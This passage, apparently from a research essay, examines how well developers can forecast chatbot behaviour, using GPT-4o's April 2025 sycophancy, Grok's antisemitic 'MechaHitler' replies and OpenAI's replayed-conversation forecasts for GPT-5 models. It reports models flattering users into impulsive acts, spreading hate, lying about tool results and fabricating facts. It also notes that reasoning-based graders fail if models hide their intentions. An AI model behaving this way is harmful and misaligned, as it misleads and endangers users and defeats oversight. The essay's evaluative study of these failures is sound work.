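$$\Delta R = \sum_k w_k\big(r_k(\text{frank}) - r_k(\text{flattering})\big)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal favours the frank answer over the flattering one by 0.30, and that each of three new changes reduces that lead by 0.12. The frank answer leads by 0.18 with one change and by 0.06 with two. With all three, it trails by 0.06, so training starts to favour flattery. Someone who tested the changes one at a time, or even in pairs, would find nothing wrong.

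The switch from frank to flattering answers can also be abrupt. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to where it started. Training multiplies the original odds of a frank answer over a flattering one by $e^{\Delta R/\beta}$, where $\Delta R$ is the frank answer's reward minus the flattering one's. If β is 0.02, the multiplier is about 20 with two of the changes and about 1/20 with all three. OpenAI's accounts don't say whether it trains this way, and memory and fresher data could affect a model in ways other than through the reward. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

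### What the tests showed and why the release went ahead

Before release, OpenAI ran the combined model on fixed sets of prompts. These offline tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, while tests for deception and hallucination (inventing facts) were used more to track progress.

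OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Judging by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, users seemed to like the update. This was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had just trained the model on thumbs ratings. A model that had learned to earn high ratings through flattery would also do well on a test that counted them, so agreement between the test and the training signal could not reveal the bias they shared.

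The only warning came from expert testers, who know the Model Spec well and spend time talking to each new model. Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style, but their testing didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results than to these vague concerns and released the update. It expected the change to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance, which implies that it predicted most people would hardly notice.

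The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model overpraised people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the model as endorsing harmful ideas. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the effect without retraining. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

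About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI said that many more of them were using it for deeply personal advice than a year before. The company had not made that use a primary focus. In terms of the weighted sum introduced earlier, the share of conversations in which flattery does damage had already grown when the update raised the rate of flattery. Overpraising someone's poem is fairly harmless, but agreeing with an angry person's plan to confront a relative may not be.

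### What the Model Spec could have told a forecaster

OpenAI published a major revision of the Model Spec on 12 February, ten weeks before the update. The Decoder quoted the revision's aim that models should be a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published the same day, reported that its models' adherence to the Spec had improved significantly since the previous May on a new set of challenging prompts. The company attributed most of the improvement to better training and some to changes in the rules.

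Given the Model Spec and the February results, it was reasonable to expect less flattery in the spring. But the results described the models OpenAI had in February, and each update brings new training that can undo them. The Model Spec predicts behaviour only to the extent that training gives its rules enough weight against everything else that earns reward, and in April user feedback favoured flattery.

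The Model Spec also sets a warm and empathetic default style. OpenAI acknowledged that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects. A reader of the document could tell that OpenAI wanted both warmth and honest criticism, but not which of the two training had made stronger.

### How closely models follow their specifications

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 16 models from six developers adhered to whole specifications, and cited the GPT-4o episode as a reason for outside audits. The study split three published documents into 118 statements and used GPT-4.1 to write prompts testing each one, keeping 20 prompts per statement. A judge model then decided whether each answer complied.

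Their main measure was whether a developer's model followed the developer's own rules, as scored by the developer's own judge. Anthropic's models scored 0.816, OpenAI's 0.759 and Google's 0.64. Google's score is based on rules written in 2022 for a research system called Sparrow, and those rules may not apply to the company's current models. The scores don't show how often models follow the rules in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts likely to produce a mix of good and bad answers.

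Some of the failures came from faults in the rules. OpenAI's rule on preventing imminent harm called for disclaimers and generic advice, so judges marked several models down for explaining how to perform CPR. These explanations broke the rule's wording but served its purpose. A forecaster who relied on the rule's text would have predicted the models' behaviour wrongly, though most readers would probably have preferred what the models did.

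OpenAI published its own evaluation, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, in March 2026. Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 short test conversations for 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, graded each response from 1 to 7 using a short rubric. Only a median grade of 6 or 7 counted as compliance.

| Model | Compliant responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
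| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Older models are at some disadvantage because OpenAI changed the rules after training them, but Guo and Wolfe think much of the improvement is real. They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously because they didn't weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. The prompts are simple and everyday, so they resemble normal use more than trick questions do, but there are fewer than three per clause on average. If a model broke a rule in 20% of relevant conversations, three independent prompts would show no violation about half the time. A test like this could miss a moderate rise in flattery while the overall score went up.

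Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested models against both the Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution to see whether a model follows its own developer's rules better than another developer's. For each rule they wrote four prompts: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an adversarial attempt to make the model break the rule. To estimate how much easier one document was to follow than the other, they also tested three models from companies with no connection to either.

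Anthropic's Claude models scored 12 to 13 points higher on Anthropic's document than on OpenAI's. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 12.3 points higher, so the gap does not by itself show a benefit of training. After subtracting the average difference for the unrelated models, Rhodes and Singer estimated each model's advantage on its own company's document at 3.8 and 2.5 points for the two Claude models and −2.7 for GPT-4o. None of these estimates could be distinguished from zero. Training towards a document may still improve behaviour, but if so, the improvement seems to extend to the other company's rules.

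The same study found that GPT-4o broke the Model Spec's mandatory rules on 58 of 160 prompts (36.2%), whereas the two Claude models broke them about 19% of the time. OpenAI had trained this version of GPT-4o sixteen months before the date of the Model Spec edition used in the test, so it may have broken some rules that didn't exist when it was trained. On a matched set of prompts, GPT-5.5, which came out four months after that edition, had a violation rate of 31.7% for the mandatory rules, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o and 22.0% and 23.2% for the Claude models.

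These percentages depend heavily on which model grades the answers. On a subset scored by three judge models, GPT-4o's violation rate was 35.0% with a Claude judge, 22.5% with a Google judge and 42.5% with an OpenAI judge. The ranking of the tested models hardly changed, so a buyer could use such results to choose between them. But a developer could not rely on the results to tell whether a fault occurs in 2% or 4% of conversations.

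### Cases that the rules do not settle

Even a perfectly obedient model would be hard to predict where two rules conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They took 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, so obeying the user and serving the business require different answers.

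The researchers put more than 300,000 requests to twelve models and scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. They measured disagreement as the spread of these scores across models. They also had three judge models check the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. An answer counted as a failure if most judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

All five models failed together on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of requests where they disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues argue that this difference points to faults in the document, because consistent rules should usually allow at least one of five very different answers. In some cases, giving information on a risky subject breaks a safety rule, and refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions.

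Another possible explanation is that some requests are hard, so models disagree and make mistakes even though the rules are clear. The judges also had trouble applying the document. Any two of them agreed on roughly 70% of answers, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a user asked for a homeschool science course without evolution or climate change, one judge accepted the outline because it contained no falsehoods, and another rejected it because it left out established science.

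Disagreement between models trained towards the same document still helps a forecaster see where reading the document is not enough. But in April 2025 the rule against sycophancy was explicit, and the updated GPT-4o broke it anyway.

### An unmeasured behaviour and an outweighed warning

OpenAI failed to measure sycophancy before the release, and it also gave too little weight to its expert testers' unease. Better prediction would probably have fixed the first failure. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy before and knew that a reward signal can have quirks, so it had reason to suspect that the training would make the model more sycophantic, but it had no estimate of how much. Comparing the old and new models on a few thousand realistic requests for advice would have provided one, and so might the deployment simulation that OpenAI later used for the GPT-5 models. Users noticed the effect within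 days, so even a fairly crude test should have found it.

The testers' warning is a harder case because it was already a prediction of sorts, and it was right. OpenAI had the warning before launch but gave more weight to the A/B test results. Measuring the rate of flattery would have made the warning harder to dismiss, but OpenAI would still have had to decide how much flattery was too much and whether the model's popularity could excuse it.

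It's also easy to overrate the testers in hindsight, because OpenAI doesn't report how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. Suppose one update in ten is bad and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad ones. If they also feel uneasy about 40% of the good ones, their unease raises the chance of a bad update from 10% to only 18%, compared with 64% if they feel uneasy about just 5% of the good ones. OpenAI could find out which is closer to the truth by having testers write down specific predictions before each launch and scoring them afterwards, much as Chan proposed for developers.

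### What OpenAI changed and what later figures show

In its second account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems of personality, reliability, deception and hallucination block a launch, even when the only evidence was a rough proxy or a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It also planned an opt-in early trial for users, better offline tests and A/B measures, and fuller notes on each update. OpenAI had already said that it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction in training.

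The new tests cover the behaviour OpenAI had failed to measure, and the blocking rule is a response to the testers' warning that was outweighed. The rule still leaves a good deal to judgment, because OpenAI didn't say how strong a tester's objection has to be to block a release. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan suggests a way for outsiders to check such promises. Developers would report a test result for every behaviour in their specification, or explain why there is none, and then publish adherence results from actual use. He recognises that this could encourage developers to write vaguer rules or leave out the ones they expect to break.

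Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists preliminary figures from real conversations with gpt-5-main, the successor to GPT-4o. They show sycophancy falling by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These falls are large, but they are relative changes, so they don't show how common flattery was before or after. A fall of 69% could take the rate from 10% to 3.1% or from 1% to 0.31%. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, thought that the standard GPT-5 had improved in this respect but that its sycophancy "still isn't great".

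Later work on a related problem suggests that GPT-5 could still be improved a lot. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the August version of ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental-health experts on the model's responses to people in distress. It reported that undesired responses had dropped by 65–80%. It also created new test sets for the launch, which fits its promise to measure more kinds of behaviour, though an inadequate response to someone in distress isn't always flattery.

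The figures support the claim that OpenAI got better at training models not to flatter. They are much weaker evidence about the release process, because better training would produce the same fall even if the new checks had never stopped anything. If OpenAI held back an update because of how it behaved, even though users liked it in an A/B test, that would be evidence for the checks.

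## Grok in July 2025: a few lines of instructions changed the behaviour

On Tuesday 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said that the underlying model hadn't changed, and blamed old instructions that a software update had accidentally added to the model's input. GPT-4o, by contrast, began to flatter people after OpenAI had retrained it.

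Users can tag @grok in a post, and Grok replies publicly in the thread. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok claimed a woman in a screenshot was celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. It pointed to the surname Steinberg on an account apparently unrelated to her and added "every damn time". When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with "this problem", Grok named Hitler. CBS News reported that Grok several times admitted it had identified the wrong person, then continued making antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation.

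### xAI's explanation

xAI published its explanation on Saturday 12 July. The account is the company's own, and it includes no logs or test scores that outsiders could check.

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI updated some code that handles posts before they reach the model. The update brought back old instructions, which were supposed to be out of use, and appended eleven lines to Grok's input. Many of the lines look harmless, such as instructions to reply in the language of the post, leave out links, admit when it was guessing and promise no actions. Others described a character who was "maximally based" (internet slang for unapologetically outspoken) and sceptical of mainstream authority and media. Staff noticed bad replies on Tuesday morning and disabled Grok on X at 3:13 p.m., a little over 16 hours after the update.

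To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, which are experiments that remove or alter one part of a system to see whether an effect disappears. It held three lines responsible:

1. Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
2. "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."
3. "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating what the post already says.

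According to xAI, these lines made Grok put being engaging ahead of its core values. xAI said they also made Grok follow the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused. The company deleted all the appended instructions, removed the old code, and tested the repaired system on simulations of the threads that had triggered the bad replies. It didn't say how often Grok misbehaved with or without each line, so it is unclear whether each line it called "responsible" was necessary for the bad replies or only made the problem somewhat worse.

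### The same model under different instructions

If xAI's account is right, the incident comes close to a controlled experiment on deployment conditions. The model had the same weights on Monday evening and Tuesday morning, and it served the same website and much the same users. A forecaster therefore could not have predicted the change from knowledge of the model's training alone.

Training still mattered, because it determined how the model would respond to the added lines. Musk wrote on 12 July, in a post that Maginative quotes, that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the foundation model level. The "toxic persona" feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o suggests how instructions might bring out such material. Among jailbreak prompts, which are meant to make a model break its rules, this feature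 activated most strongly on those meant to change the model's identity. Nobody has published a similar analysis of Grok.

There are reasons to be cautious about xAI's account. The company was due to release its next version of Grok the day after the incident, which gave it a motive to blame old code rather than its models. It had also changed Grok's instructions twice in two days. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* reports that the company added new lines to Grok's published system prompt on Sunday evening, about 31 hours before the code update. One of them asked Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them. xAI deleted that line soon after the incident, but its explanation doesn't mention it. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) found that a similar permission was back in the published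 prompt by 12 July. xAI evidently didn't think the permission was dangerous on its own, but outsiders can't tell whether it made the effect of the appended lines worse.

The historian Angus Johnston, cited by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok into posting offensive content. If Grok brought up antisemitic themes in threads that had none, copying the tone of the thread cannot be the whole explanation. But the published lines and the appended ones are both deployment conditions, so this dispute affects which instructions caused the behaviour more than whether instructions caused it. Only an unannounced change to the model itself would undermine the comparison.

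### Why testing one line at a time could miss the problem

The effect of an instruction to match the tone of a post depends on the thread, and the tester controls only the instruction. In a friendly thread it makes Grok friendlier, which a tester might well count as an improvement, but in a thread full of abuse, following it means adding more abuse.

Small effects can also multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of an extremist reply start at 1 to 100,000 and that each of the three lines multiplies them by ten. A hostile thread also multiplies them by ten. If a tester adds one line and tries it on 1,000 ordinary posts, the odds for each post are 1 to 10,000, so the tester has about a 10% chance of seeing any extremist replies. With all three lines and a hostile thread, the odds rise to 1 to 10, or about one reply in eleven.

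Instructions can reverse each other's effects. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports an experiment on two Gemini models that independently varied whether the system prompt and the user's prompt were neutral or focused on security. The table shows recall, the share of cases a model caught out of all those it should have caught.

| Model | System prompt | Recall with a neutral user's prompt | Recall with a security-focused user's prompt | Change in points |
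|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Neutral | 52.8% | 67.4% | +14.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Security-focused | 98.5% | 85.7% | −12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Neutral | 45.1% | 71.1% | +26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Security-focused | 97.8% | 93.1% | −4.7 |

For Gemini 3 Flash, the security wording in the user's prompt raised recall by 14.6 points under a neutral system prompt and lowered it by 12.8 points under a security-minded one. The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

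$$(85.7 - 98.5) - (67.4 - 52.8) = -27.4$$

Part of this is unavoidable, because the separate gains would add up to a recall of 113%. But the 100% limit can't explain why recall fell. Someone who had tested each prompt separately would have expected the combination to be the best of the four, but for both models it was worse than the security-minded system prompt alone.

The obvious remedy is to test every combination, as *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) does with two kinds of system prompt and four optional features of the user's wording. That design has 2 × 2⁴ = 32 combinations. Ten optional instructions give

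$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

combinations, and the eleven lines in xAI's account give 2,048. At 1,000 test conversations each, the ten instructions would need over a million conversations. Testers can economise, since a few dozen well-chosen combinations are enough to include every on-off setting of any three lines. Even so, they would have to repeat those tests across many kinds of thread.

These numbers are a serious problem for a developer who wants to forecast how its model will behave under any prompt an operator might write. xAI's problem was smaller because it needed to test only the combination it was about to use. xAI says it tests Grok's system prompt before release against the range of personas found on X. The code update then changed the instructions Grok received, so any earlier test results applied to a different set.

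### Experiments that hold the model fixed

Other experiments confirm that instructions and context can have large effects, although the size varies greatly between models. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' default output with their output when asked to play various characters, keeping the rest of the prompt and the social group being discussed the same. Dictator personas raised toxicity more than other personas did. The increase was pronounced in Qwen and DeepSeek and close to zero in Hunyuan. In *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), models decided how much of a sum of money to give away. Short, neutral system prompts mostly made little difference. A more elaborate prompt made several models markedly more generous but barely affected Claude's choices.

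A model's answers can depend heavily on how a question is worded. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) gave GPT-4o equivalent wordings of the trolley problem, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several. The share of utilitarian answers ranged from 14% to 100%. A model's refusal rate on an identical prompt also shifted markedly between dates. The suggested cause is a change to OpenAI's safety filters or other software around the model, similar to what xAI says happened to Grok. OpenAI's interface returns a code that identifies this configuration, which researchers could report so that others can spot such changes.

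Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured the effect of scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times and combine the results. He ran six models through 60,112 scored tests of bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusal. Two of the three scaffolds changed the overall safety score by less than 2 percentage points. The third, which splits a question into parts for separate calls, lowered it by an average of 7.3 points. On the flattery questions, that scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so a forecast based on the average would have been badly wrong for both models, and in the wrong direction for Llama 4.

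Some of what Gringras measured comes from the test format. The scaffold often dropped the multiple-choice options when it split up a question, and asking the flattery questions without options was enough to raise scores by 19.6 points. The two formats also used different scoring methods. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), rewording the judge model's instructions moved DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses from 13.3% to 37.5%. Modest prompt effects in studies that rely on a single judge therefore call for some caution, though scoring could hardly account for a swing from 14% to 100%.

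Differences between models can persist when the system prompt changes. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether assistants support their users' independence, found that system prompts shifted the scores and changed the order of models in the middle of the ranking, but the gap between the leading models and the rest remained.

None of these experiments used xAI's three lines or threads from X. The closest evidence on tone comes from *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025), which found that instructions about role and style sometimes made a model put style ahead of relevance to the task. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected more than a million posts from conversations with Grok on X between March and October 2025. Software flagged 0.09% of Grok's replies as toxic. Annotators who read the flagged replies found that most of the toxicity came from users asking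 Grok to play a character or from Grok copying a user's hostile tone. This fits xAI's diagnosis, but the study had no comparison group.

The 0.09% figure also shows that a long-run average can reveal little about a short failure. The software flagged no identity attacks, even though the period included 8 July. Moderators had probably deleted many of the worst posts before the researchers collected them, and the software may have missed others. Even if the record were complete and spread evenly over the seven months, only about 0.3% of it would come from those 16 hours.

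### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

Several observers thought the outcome was predictable. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he wasn't surprised, because language models first learn from unfiltered online text. In an earlier case, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after Twitter users got it to praise Hitler within a day. In May 2025, Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial and repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI had blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. The blogger thezvi wrote that perhaps people should have seen the July episode coming.

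That record justified expecting more trouble of some kind. The Sunday instructions gave a fair idea of its direction, but they gave little reason to expect that Grok would go as far as praising Hitler. An expert quoted in Fortune (2025) on 8 July called the instructions more aggressive than the earlier ones and saw them as part of a shift to the right. The Decoder describes New York Times tests in which Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right by 11 July, mostly because of simple edits to the prompt. Its answers on social topics such as abortion still leaned left.

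Outsiders could not have based a forecast on the line that xAI blamed first, about offending people who are politically correct, because they had never seen it. Willison did not find it in the history of xAI's published prompts. Even after the incident, experts disagreed about the kind of cause. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing of New York University said a change in training was a more likely explanation than a system prompt. He was judging the published "politically incorrect" line, before xAI had disclosed the others.

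The wording of Grok's prompt had also been a poor guide to its behaviour before. Since May, the published prompt had described Grok as "extremely skeptical" and told it not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. Yet in the following weeks Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", the opposite of what those instructions suggested at face value.

xAI was in a much better position than outsiders. The old instructions were in its own code, and if they had once been in use, it may have had records of how Grok behaved under them. Reading the eleven lines might have raised a worry about offensive replies, but two of the three that xAI blamed are the sort of advice that any company might give a chatbot to make it sound less stilted. Running them on hostile threads would have told the company far more. It did this after the incident, and could have done it before if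 it had known that the lines would be in the model's input.

Even a thorough test of the instructions would not have covered everything Grok might read. Within days of its release, Grok 4 ran into trouble when people asked for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Willison recounts that xAI responded by editing the prompt again.

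## Replaying real conversations to forecast the GPT-5 models

After the Grok incident, xAI tested its repaired system on simulations of the threads that had gone wrong. OpenAI's deployment simulation also tests a model on replayed conversations, but it does so before release and uses ordinary ChatGPT conversations instead of known failures. Williams and colleagues' test of the method, published in June 2026, is probably the most thorough public attempt so far to forecast how often a model will misbehave in use and then check the forecasts. The simulation predicted most of the large changes between models. But on the score the researchers had chosen in advance, it did no better than assuming the new model would behave like the old one.

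### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Researchers sample users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to the sampled message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment built to resemble the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
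4. The researchers add any important discoveries to their list, freeze the instructions for the model that grades the replies, and record a forecast rate for each kind of misbehaviour.
5. After the release, they run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues write X → Y for model X replying to openings from model Y's conversations. The simulated rate of a misbehaviour m serves directly as the forecast:

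$$\hat r_m(X) = r_m(X \to Y)$$

In the weighted sum introduced earlier, the shares of use come from the random sample and the rates come from the new model. Nobody has to list the contexts or guess how common each one is, because common contexts turn up often in the sample. But the shares reflect recent use, so the forecast will be wrong to the extent that people use the new model differently.

The simulation also covers only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users would react to the new model or how a fault might build up over a long exchange. The earlier turns contain the old model's answers, which may influence the new model's tone. In early trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates, so the researchers kept the single-reply version.

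### The conversations, the misbehaviours and the graders

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions. All came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all use by OpenAI staff, enterprise customers, and users of the API or the coding agent Codex, so the forecasts apply only to some consumer chats.

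The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as hate, harassment, help with violent crime, and replies that encourage emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly about honesty and diligence, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to work in the background. Flattery isn't on the list, although one category covers replies that reinforce delusions. A simulation using this list would have measured only part of GPT-4o's flattery problem of April 2025, unless the audit had detected it as a new kind of misbehaviour.

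GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies. For the honesty categories, it also read the reasoning the new model wrote before answering, and some definitions depend on that reasoning. For example, a "fabricated fact" is something the model presents as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise. Such a grader would become much less useful if future models reasoned less legibly or learned to hide their intentions.

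Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair but hides the grader's errors. If the grader overlooks half of all hateful replies, the forecast and the observed rate will match even though both are half the true rate. The results therefore show how well OpenAI can predict its own measurements. Given how much judge models disagreed in the tests of written rules, those measurements could differ considerably from what a human reader would count.

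### Two ways to score a forecast

For most of their analysis, the researchers use the multiplicative error:

$$E = \max\left(\frac{\hat r}{r},\ \frac{r}{\hat r}\right)$$

For hate, the simulation forecast a rate of $\hat r = 25.1$ cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the observed rate was $r = 39.0$. The forecast was too low by a factor of 39.0/25.1, or about 1.6. If the simulation used 200,000 openings, the forecast was based on about 50 cases, and chance would typically shift it by about 14%. So sampling error explains only a small part of the gap.

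The simulation underestimated the increase in hate, but its error of 1.6 was smaller than those of two alternative forecasts. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's observed rate of 17.9 would have given an error of 2.2. The other alternative used Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's term for real conversations selected because earlier models had misbehaved in them. OpenAI uses these prompts in launch decisions and reports the results in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. To turn such a result into a forecast, the researchers fitted a line relating three earlier models' test results to their rates in real use. For hate, this gave 18.6, an error of 2.1.

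The multiplicative error is easy to understand but awkward for statistical tests, so the researchers registered a different score, the log loss:

$$L(p) = -\big(q\log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\big)$$

Here p is the forecast rate and q is the observed share of replies with the misbehaviour. A lower loss is better, and stating the true rate gives the lowest loss on average. A forecast of exactly zero would make the loss infinite if even one real case occurred, so the researchers turned K cases in N replies into a rate of (K + ½)/(N + 1).

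Because the log loss gives frequent misbehaviours far more influence than rare ones, a method can have a lower loss in most categories and still have a higher loss on average. In units of 0.00001, the simulation's loss was 6.0 lower than the no-change assumption's for hate, but 99.6 higher for fabricated facts, which are about eight times as common.

### Large changes and small ones

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 misbehaviours in each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They made the forecasts for the two older models in retrospect. The median multiplicative error was 1.5, although the largest errors were roughly ten times that. Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

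The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some misbehaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others and tend to stay that way from one model to the next. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
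| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The simulation's best result was for lying about tools, where the rate more than tripled and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. But across all 20 misbehaviours, the median error calculated from the published rates was about 1.5 both for the simulation and for assuming no change. The worst error was 21 for the simulation and about 5 for assuming no change.

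The researchers argue that large changes matter most when deciding whether to release a model. They counted how often each method correctly predicted the direction of change when a rate rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5. In the 13 such cases where they could compare the two methods, the simulation was right 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no direction, which the researchers counted as wrong. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times.

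The simulation also beat the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 GPT-5.4 categories with large changes, but in only 3 of the other 9. Splitting the categories this way somewhat favours the simulation, because assuming no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every large-change category. Before a release, a developer would not know which categories would change that much, and would have to decide whether to believe a forecast of a large change.

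Still, a forecaster who always assumes no change can never warn that a model will get worse. OpenAI could have used the simulation to learn in advance that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, and that hateful content would increase. Such warnings may be more useful than a good average score to a company deciding what to fix before launch.

### The amended preregistration

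The researchers had publicly registered their predictions and tests. They predicted that the simulation would forecast more accurately than either the assumption of no change or the difficult prompts, and that no new kind of misalignment would appear above a certain rate. They filed the first version on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they filed new forecasts. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the new forecasts were made without knowledge of the results.

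Two corrections followed after the team had seen the outcomes. The estimates from difficult prompts contained a programming error, and fixing it made them more accurate. The registered rate of fabricated facts for GPT-5.2 was also wrong, at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. That mistake had made the no-change assumption look much worse than it was. Williams and colleagues give the results at each stage:

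| Forecasts | Wins against no change | p | Wins against difficult prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but blind to outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The p-values come from a sign-flip test. For each of the nine categories of misbehaviour, the researchers took the difference between the simulation's loss and the alternative's. They then reversed the signs of these differences in every possible combination and counted how often the simulation did at least as well against the alternative as it actually had. This happened in 24 of the 512 combinations, which gives a p-value of 0.047.

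The final comparison with no change (p = 0.66) does not support the simulation. The researchers also warn against treating the 0.047 as confirmation of their prediction, because they corrected the figures after seeing the outcomes. Only the March forecasts were made entirely before the release, and they did not clearly beat either alternative.

The comparison between the simulation and the assumption of no change depends heavily on a few misbehaviours. Correcting the one wrong figure for fabricated facts accounts for nearly all of the shift between the April result and the final one. The simulation would have done better than the assumption on average if the researchers had left that category out, and much worse if they had left out lying about tools. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) later noted that the software that strips personal details from conversations may cause false alarms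 for fabricated facts, so the category that decided the result may also be one of the least reliable. Twenty misbehaviours that affect the average so unequally are too few to show whether the simulation predicts better than assuming no change.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* presents the method as having "held up". That is fair for the direction of large changes but not for the comparison with no change. OpenAI's public summary gives only the comparison for large changes.

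### Where the errors came from

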